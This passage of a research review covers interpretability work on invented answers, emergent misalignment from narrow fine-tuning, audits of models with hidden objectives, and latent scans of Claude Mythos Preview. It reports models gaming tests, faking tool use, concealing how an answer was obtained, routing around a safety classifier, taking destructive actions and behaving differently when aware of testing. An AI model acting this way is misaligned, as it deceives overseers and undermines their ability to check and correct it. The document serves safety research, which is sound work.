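When a model lacks a fact, it can either respond that it doesn't know or invent an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". A model trained to predict text naturally does this, because the name of a sport is likely to come next. When the researchers asked the same question in a chat, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

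Their graphs suggest that this refusal is the model's default in a chat. A group of "can't answer" latents gets input from latents that respond to the chat format, whatever the question. Latents for unfamiliar names add to this input. When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" latents, and the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues reversed both outcomes, though not equally well. When they activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those latents on the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the latents for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger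 than the latents' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can explain one kind of false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who contributed to the study, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the "known answer" latents were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these latents strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

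The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it had also learned which papers he wrote. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper in his field was a reasonable guess. If this explanation is right, models should often invent answers about people whose names they recognise but about whom they have learned little, and do so less often about complete strangers. The explanation doesn't cover false claims that a model learned from its training data, because the model then has an answer to give.

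The work built on Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who had found latents for known and unknown names in open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent in a sparse autoencoder, they then calculated

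$$s = f_{\text{unknown}}-f_{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names in that group that activate the latent. A latent active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a latent that worked for all four kinds of name, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across them. It fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men". They found the best latent for known names in the same way, with the terms reversed.

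Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every time. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the latent's direction, refusals fell sharply. The second result is better evidence that the model normally uses the latent, because the first came from adding a vector about twice as large as the residual stream.

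Producing false answers by amplifying the known-name latent was harder. Refusals fell only slightly, although in one example the model went from refusing a question about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, to making up an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that the unknown-name latent causes refusals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the known-name latent causes made-up answers.

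Ferrando and colleagues could make Gemma refuse a question about a famous player by amplifying the unknown-name latent, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't make Claude do the same by amplifying its latents for unfamiliar names. The models may work differently, but the interventions also differed. Ferrando and colleagues steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message, so they may have more directly affected the decision to refuse.

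They also found that these latents affect whether the model looks up a fact. Some attention heads extract facts from a name and carry them to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to familiar names. Amplifying the unknown-name latent lowered the heads' attention even to names the model knew. A model that gives a wrong answer about a familiar person may therefore have the fact but fail to retrieve it, so someone investigating the error could check these heads as well as the latents for refusal.

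A latent for unfamiliar names won't catch an error like the Karpathy citation, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty inside a model when it had chosen to answer. In an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they found a latent that was usually more active just before a wrong answer than just before a right one. It also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. Given one right and one wrong answer, comparing the latent's activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it would miss many errors.

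### Answers chosen in advance

In these cases the model finds an answer from information in the question, but in others it chooses the answer first and writes the text before it to fit. Lindsey and colleagues found this when Claude wrote a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the next line, latents for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active in the model. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

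When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated latents for other final words in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other tokens. This is strong evidence that the model had selected a final word before it wrote the line, at least in these poems.

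Working backwards from a target is harmless when planning a rhyme, but it can make a calculation misleading. In another prompt, the model's written working was supposed to reach a target answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model worked backwards from that answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A reader would think that the value had produced the answer. If the target is wrong, correcting the intermediate value won't remove the cause of the error, because the model chose that value to fit the target.

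### How much the traces cover

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where the method had worked. These examples can show that a mechanism exists, but not how many of Claude's invented facts or wrong sums come from it. Even in these cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For example, they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks latents for some of the words.

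Some mechanisms also operate on prompts other than the ones where researchers found them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three graphs shared many latents. They then replaced the latents for "small" with latents for "hot" from an English prompt. The model gave a word for the opposite of "hot" in all three languages, so it must use some of the same mechanisms in each. A fault in those shared mechanisms could affect answers in all three languages.

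In the same example, the graph couldn't trace how the latents for "opposite" helped to produce "large", because they did so by changing where attention heads attended. The difference that Ferrando and colleagues found between known and unknown names was also in where heads attended. When a wrong answer involves retrieving a fact from earlier in the prompt, patching the attention heads may therefore reveal more than a graph.

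None of the open models in these studies is newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out in October 2024. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them another way to answer the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied. If a newer model writes the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", and still gets the final answer wrong, it probably has a different fault, because it doesn't have to find both facts in a single pass through its layers.

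## Harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can cause faults that seem unrelated to those examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the same kind of flawed code came with an educational purpose, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it.

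Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that bad advice has the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, such as one asking what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded replies as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on wrong answers about maths, science, health or cars gave misaligned replies 56% to 71% of the time. The model trained on insecure code did so only about 20% of the time, partly because it often replied with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned.

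Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had, which suggests that the misalignment doesn't come from fine-tuning wearing away safety training. They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training strengthened a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already had.

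### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the text from its original training. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test prompts and calculated how much each latent's average activity had changed:

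$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most. A latent can rise without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and graded its replies. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. This left ten latents that could make the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They interpreted the ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

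| Latent | Rank by rise in activity | Misaligned replies when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 15% |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | 9% |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 8% |
| Understatement | 249 | 7% |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 6% |
| First-person narrative | 573 | 6% |

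None of the nine latents that rose most is among the ten. Steering was therefore essential, because someone who read only the descriptions of the top few latents would have missed all ten.

### The "toxic persona"

The strongest latent responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play a character. When Wang and colleagues added it to GPT-4o, the model replied like a comically evil villain.

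One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the model's representation of a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. The model also associates that character with other harmful behaviour, so it starts to produce that behaviour too.

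Several results support this account. In the main experiments, the rise in the toxic-persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The reasoning models' written reasoning sometimes included descriptions of themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. Mentions of personas other than ChatGPT were more common in models rewarded for bad advice than in those rewarded for good advice.

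The latent doesn't explain everything the fine-tuned models did. On a separate test of factual accuracy, adding it to GPT-4o produced no wrong answers, while the models fine-tuned on bad advice were wrong 61% to 92% of the time. The latent seems to explain the models' malice better than their bad advice. Adding the latent for sarcasm and satire did produce wrong answers, but no single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that tracing circuits may be necessary to find out how the latents work together.

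### How much bad data it takes

Real training data is more likely to contain some bad examples than to consist entirely of them, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. For health, misalignment first appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, and it affected 5.8% of replies. For code, it first appeared at 75% and affected only 0.7% of replies. When all the answers were wrong, 61.5% of replies were misaligned for health and 17.7% for code.

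The toxic-persona latent had already risen substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, before the test found any misaligned replies. Developers might be able to monitor it to catch a problem that ordinary testing misses. However, Wang and colleagues had selected the latent using prompts known to draw out the misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that they could have found it without knowing what to look for. When they later ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents came in the top 100. But they would still have needed to measure a behaviour to find out which of the 100 mattered.

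A better test of the warning came from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked its code. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but the toxic-persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The cheating model also behaved worse on other tests. When a question required a tool it didn't have, it pretended to have used the tool 17.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the honest model. The latent was therefore more active in a model that showed a kind of misbehaviour Wang and colleagues hadn't used to select the latent.

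A little good data could also reverse the misalignment. Fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code and four examples at a time, reduced its misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1% after 120 examples. The remainder came from a single ambiguous reply. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% after 140 examples, but that model then wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject may therefore suppress the wider misalignment without undoing the original training.

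Later work gives reasons to be careful about this apparent cure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and data, but anyone repeating that experiment should match the lengths of the answers.

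A model with a low score may also be misaligned only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that diluting the bad data with good data, or later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples, can leave a model that passes the standard tests but becomes broadly misaligned when a prompt contains a particular trigger. This may be why the toxic-persona latent's activation rises in mixtures that seem safe. Researchers could check this by using prompts that resemble the bad examples to test models trained on 5% bad data.

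### Latents that cause harm and latents that prevent it

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to look for latents that model diffing might miss. They compared good and bad answers from two models, using 35 pairs from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the 100 latents that attribution ranked highest and the 100 whose activity differed most from that of an aligned model. The latents found by attribution influenced the misbehaviour more often and had a larger average effect.

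One latent increased both faults more than any other latent in either group. Adding it to aligned models raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must mean percentage points, because the aligned model in the first test showed no misaligned behaviour without steering. The latent responds to heated political argument and makes a model's replies aggressive and extreme, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. This complicates the persona account, because a tendency towards extreme language is broader than a villainous character and could lead a model either to threaten people or to agree with them too strongly.

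Fine-tuning can also weaken latents that keep a model helpful. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of those most effective at reducing misalignment responded to explanations, answers or practical advice. The latent whose activity fell most was especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Increasing its activity in the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every model.

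However, reducing the activity of these latents in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so losing the assistant persona probably isn't enough on its own to cause the harmful behaviour. This fits the idea that bad training strengthens a harmful persona while weakening the ordinary assistant persona that would otherwise suppress it.

### Where the personas come from

If the personas exist before fine-tuning, a model must have learned them from its original training text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind of text is responsible. The researchers first repeated the model diffing on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a copy of the original fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject, rather than with the original itself.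 This cancels out changes caused simply by training on medicine or law.

They took the 200 latents that rose most for each subject and chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment. About a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned when amplified. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for fine-tuning. When they instead chose at random from the latents that had risen, almost none had this effect.

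The latent that causes the most misalignment when steered in an aligned model isn't necessarily the one responsible for misalignment after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing that latent didn't reliably realign the fine-tuned models, although suppressing other latents in Gemma 2 did.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 harmful latents. The top documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or mocking commentary. Many came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised that latent's activity in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking had found relevant text.

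But this text didn't make the models coherently misaligned. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up some of the human-written documents and added a suitable question to each, so that the document served as the answer. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misalignment with less than 10% incoherence. Answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment under the same settings.

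The subject matter therefore contributes to the effect but isn't enough without the right form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a page about a villain wouldn't do. However, the data that produced the effect, unlike the human text, was structured as a conversation and written by a language model. Fine-tuning on human-written conversations with the same content would show which of these differences matters.

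The evidence about original training is weaker still. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the four models ever saw these documents, because the models' training data isn't public and the million documents came from a different collection. Even if the models did see them, strong activation doesn't show that the documents created the latent, and the researchers didn't have enough compute to retrain the models and find out.

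### Other explanations

If many kinds of bad data strengthen the same persona, the resulting models should change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this without a sparse autoencoder in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then took the difference:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

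Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that removing it from various misaligned models made them more aligned. These results support the idea that the models' misalignment has a shared cause, but they don't show that the cause is a persona.

Models may also share some of the components involved. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They patched each fine-tuned attention head into the original model to see how far it moved the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five of 368 for every copy. They also replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, and compared the effect with replacing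 random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, but much of it remained in the medical model. The results also come from only nine prompts and one small model. All three datasets consist of advice, so the models may share these heads because their training data had the same format.

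Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the format of the training data strongly affects misalignment. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Similar datasets therefore seem to share a direction, but not all kinds of bad data do. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad advice as code, also cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

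Li, Dai and colleagues think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which training affects a prompt more if the model already represents it as similar to the training examples. They measured the distance of a prompt $x$ from the training data as

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the original model's activation at the end of the prompt and $\mu$ is its average activation over the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. They had grouped the prompts before calculating the correlation and chosen the best layer for each model, so distance would probably predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

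They present this as evidence against the persona account. If fine-tuning switched on a general evil persona, they argue, distance from the training data shouldn't matter. When they prompted the original models to act evil, harm had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models). But in Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), so it didn't distinguish the two.

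The two accounts may also be compatible. A prompt's distance from the training data helps predict whether it will draw a harmful answer, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code produces malice rather than just poor answers. A persona could explain the malice if fine-tuning made it more active on some prompts than others. To test this, researchers could measure whether the toxic-persona latent becomes less active as prompts get further from the training data.

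### Predicting the effect of training data

Ideally, developers would know how a dataset will affect a model before they train on it. They can't predict this from distance, which in its main form is calculated only from the questions, so good and bad answers to the same medical questions would give the same distances.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Persona Vectors*, make it possible to examine the answers too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a written description of a trait and automatically finds a direction for it in the model's activations. For the trait "evil", the vector $v$ is the difference between the model's average activations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind. Developers can use $v$ to steer the model or to monitor the trait while the model runs.

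A developer could use such a vector to compare the training answers with the answers the model would give to the same questions:

$$\text{score}=\big(\bar h_{\text{training answers}}-\bar h_{\text{model's answers}}\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A high score would mean that the training answers lie further in the direction of the trait, so training on them might strengthen that trait in the model. For example, a developer could check a set of medical answers for signs of evil or sycophancy before training on it. The developer could also use the scores of individual answers to decide which ones to read first.

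The score could be wrong in either direction. Subtly incorrect medical advice might get a low score for evil because it can sound kind and professional, but Wang and colleagues found that it causes misalignment. False alarms are also likely, since the web documents that Vetter and colleagues retrieved activated harmful latents strongly but didn't make the models coherently misaligned. A developer could calibrate the score by fine-tuning a small model on a sample of the data and testing its behaviour.

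### Whether test models are too easy to read

Most of these studies use models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that this makes the models unusually easy to diagnose. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers used the difference to steer that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

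They gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. The agent could also send each model five prompts. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about the activations. The standard for success was fairly low, since for a misaligned model the agent only had to identify either the subject or that the advice was bad. The agent gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without the activation information.

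Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject, even when it isn't relevant. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

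Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the traces much weaker. In three small models trained to believe false facts, adding as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data stopped the agent from reliably identifying even the topic of the fine-tuning. The mixture also made one of the models learn the false facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces.

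The persona latents probably reflect more than a single training subject, because Wang and colleagues found them in models trained on nine different kinds of data, and Vetter and colleagues compared models trained on the same subject. But a harmful persona may be much easier to find after brief, narrow training than after a commercial model's long, varied training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy and that an autoencoder trained on the original model may not suit a model that has changed more. They suggest that crosscoders, which learn a single set of latents from both models, may work better for such models.

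## Searching a model for faults nobody has specified

Someone studying emergent misalignment already has harmful answers to compare with good ones, but an auditor checking whether a new model has any faults has no bad answer to trace and no logit difference to explain until they suspect a particular fault. The auditor must form suspicions before testing them, and a method that is good for testing may be little help in forming them. For example, if a model gives only positive feedback to people from one company and behaves normally with everyone else, an auditor who never mentions the company will see nothing odd.

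### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a reward-hacking objective, which leads a model to seek high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

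Auditors can therefore find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so we can't tell from this result how often auditors would find other faults. In a different audit that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests.

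People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess.

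The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under test and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Even by this generous standard, the auditor succeeded only 35.5% of the time with chat alone.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model text to continue without the usual chat formatting, which can reveal things that the model has learned to hide as an assistant. A second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those audits it never used the tool. Much of the improvement therefore came from the variety of prompts.

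Tools that used the model's internals helped less. They included sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). For models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average than chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

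One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 audits of a model trained on documents. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But two of the tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to internal methods. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle were applied to activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best conversational tools produced prompts to suit the investigation. Internal tools might do better with tailored prompts too. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code, the autoencoder found latents for the format of competitive programming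 problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents improve. However, the conversational tools did better even though narrow fine-tuning probably made these models' internals unusually easy to interpret.

None of the 13 conditions let the agent search the model's training data, so AuditBench can't show whether internal tools do better than that.

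### Scanning Claude during training

Developers can search their own models for faults by examining the models' internals as well as by talking to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an unusually large search of this kind. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Most of the analyses of the model's internals used early versions, and Anthropic believes the final version breaks rules less often and less seriously.

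The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, which the researchers used to find the corresponding latents in a sparse autoencoder. They also added latents that had stood out when they read individual transcripts. At intervals they sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each latent's highest activation:

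$$m_i(x)=\max_t f_i(x_t)$$

Here $f_i(x_t)$ is the strength of latent $i$ at token $t$ of transcript $x$. They flagged the transcript if $m_i(x)$ ranked in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

For each latent, a threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong. With 50 unrelated latents, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold ($1-0.99^{50}$). The researchers therefore needed a second stage, in which Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, then read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

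Most of the latents came from a list, so the scan mainly covers kinds of fault that someone has already thought of, but nobody has to know in advance what form a fault will take. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so checking only the result might not have raised any concern. Anthropic worried that rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, much as narrow bad training can cause emergent misalignment.

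Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the scan revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the latents' activity. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating the latents.

### What the latents showed when the model broke rules

In one coding session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Latents labeled as secrecy, evasion and policy violations became active, although the text mentioned none of them. Someone who looked only at the labels might conclude that the model was trying to deceive.

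The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe single activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting round a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. The verbalizer's descriptions can include false details, so they can't establish what the model intended. Still, the case is a good reason not to treat an active "concealment" latent as evidence of intent, even when its label is accurate.

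Another episode looks more like deliberate concealment. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without saying how it got it, and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion were active, but they add little because the model had written down its reason for choosing the margin. The latents are more informative about the search. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote it, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. This evidence is fairly weak because the autoencoder may not have had a latent for whatever the model was doing.

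In a session where the model searched for credentials it didn't have, the researchers steered it by subtracting a latent for unsafe and risky code. The model then did the task by ordinary means instead. Surprisingly, amplifying the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. The researchers suggest that such a latent represents both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. If so, a monitor that treats higher activity as a sign of worse intentions will sometimes be wrong.

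The researchers also looked for what makes the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut real transcripts off just before such an action, steered the model with many directions and let it continue. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, while those for frustration, paranoia or careful thinking made them less likely. The calming directions seemed to work by making the model deliberate less before it acted. The same pattern appeared without steering, so calm probably contributes to destructive actions in normal use, a cause that a search limited to latents for malice would have missed.

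Explaining how training had changed these behaviours was harder. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions had become more common since the model's original training, but the researchers couldn't attribute the increase to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better. The researchers searched for key phrases or commands from the misbehaviour and found examples that had reinforced something very similar, but they already knew which behaviour to search for.

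### Tests that the model may recognise

If a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested, its test results don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. The model may not mention what it has noticed, so Anthropic looked for signs of it in the activations. The researchers applied the activation verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in automated behavioural tests, leaving out tests that openly mentioned evaluation. In 7.6% of turns, the model's words or the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test, and in most of these the model didn't say so. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

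The rate is higher when counted by conversation, with about 29% of separate conversations showing at least some unspoken awareness. The verbalizer doesn't indicate test awareness everywhere, since it did so in only seven of roughly 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. But that work was less dramatic than many of the tests, and false alarms might be more common in high-stakes conversations. The researchers built a separate probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

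To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, researchers subtracted three directions from an early version of the model, which represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they also steered with directions unrelated to safety. Suppressing test awareness made the model moderately more misaligned, mainly because it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and compliance with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the assistant increased less, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without any steering.

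Anthropic had found a similar effect in Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes two explanations from that model's system card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Or it may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right shouldn't be very hard. One way would be to check whether the test-awareness direction also becomes active during real attempts at misuse, which the ordinary coding sessions can't show. If it does, the tests are a better guide to real behaviour than the steering result suggests.

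The verbalizer and the sparse autoencoder sometimes disagreed. In one training task, the model deleted a test file to get around an instruction not to modify the tests. The model never mentioned a grader. The verbalizer mentioned one on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no autoencoder latents for it. They trust the verbalizer and suspect that their autoencoder was too small to learn the concept. However, the prompt had told the model that its reward depended on passing tests, so the verbalizer may have been picking up that information rather than any reasoning by the model about how to satisfy a grader. The researchers didn't test whether these representations affected what the model did.

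### Later system cards

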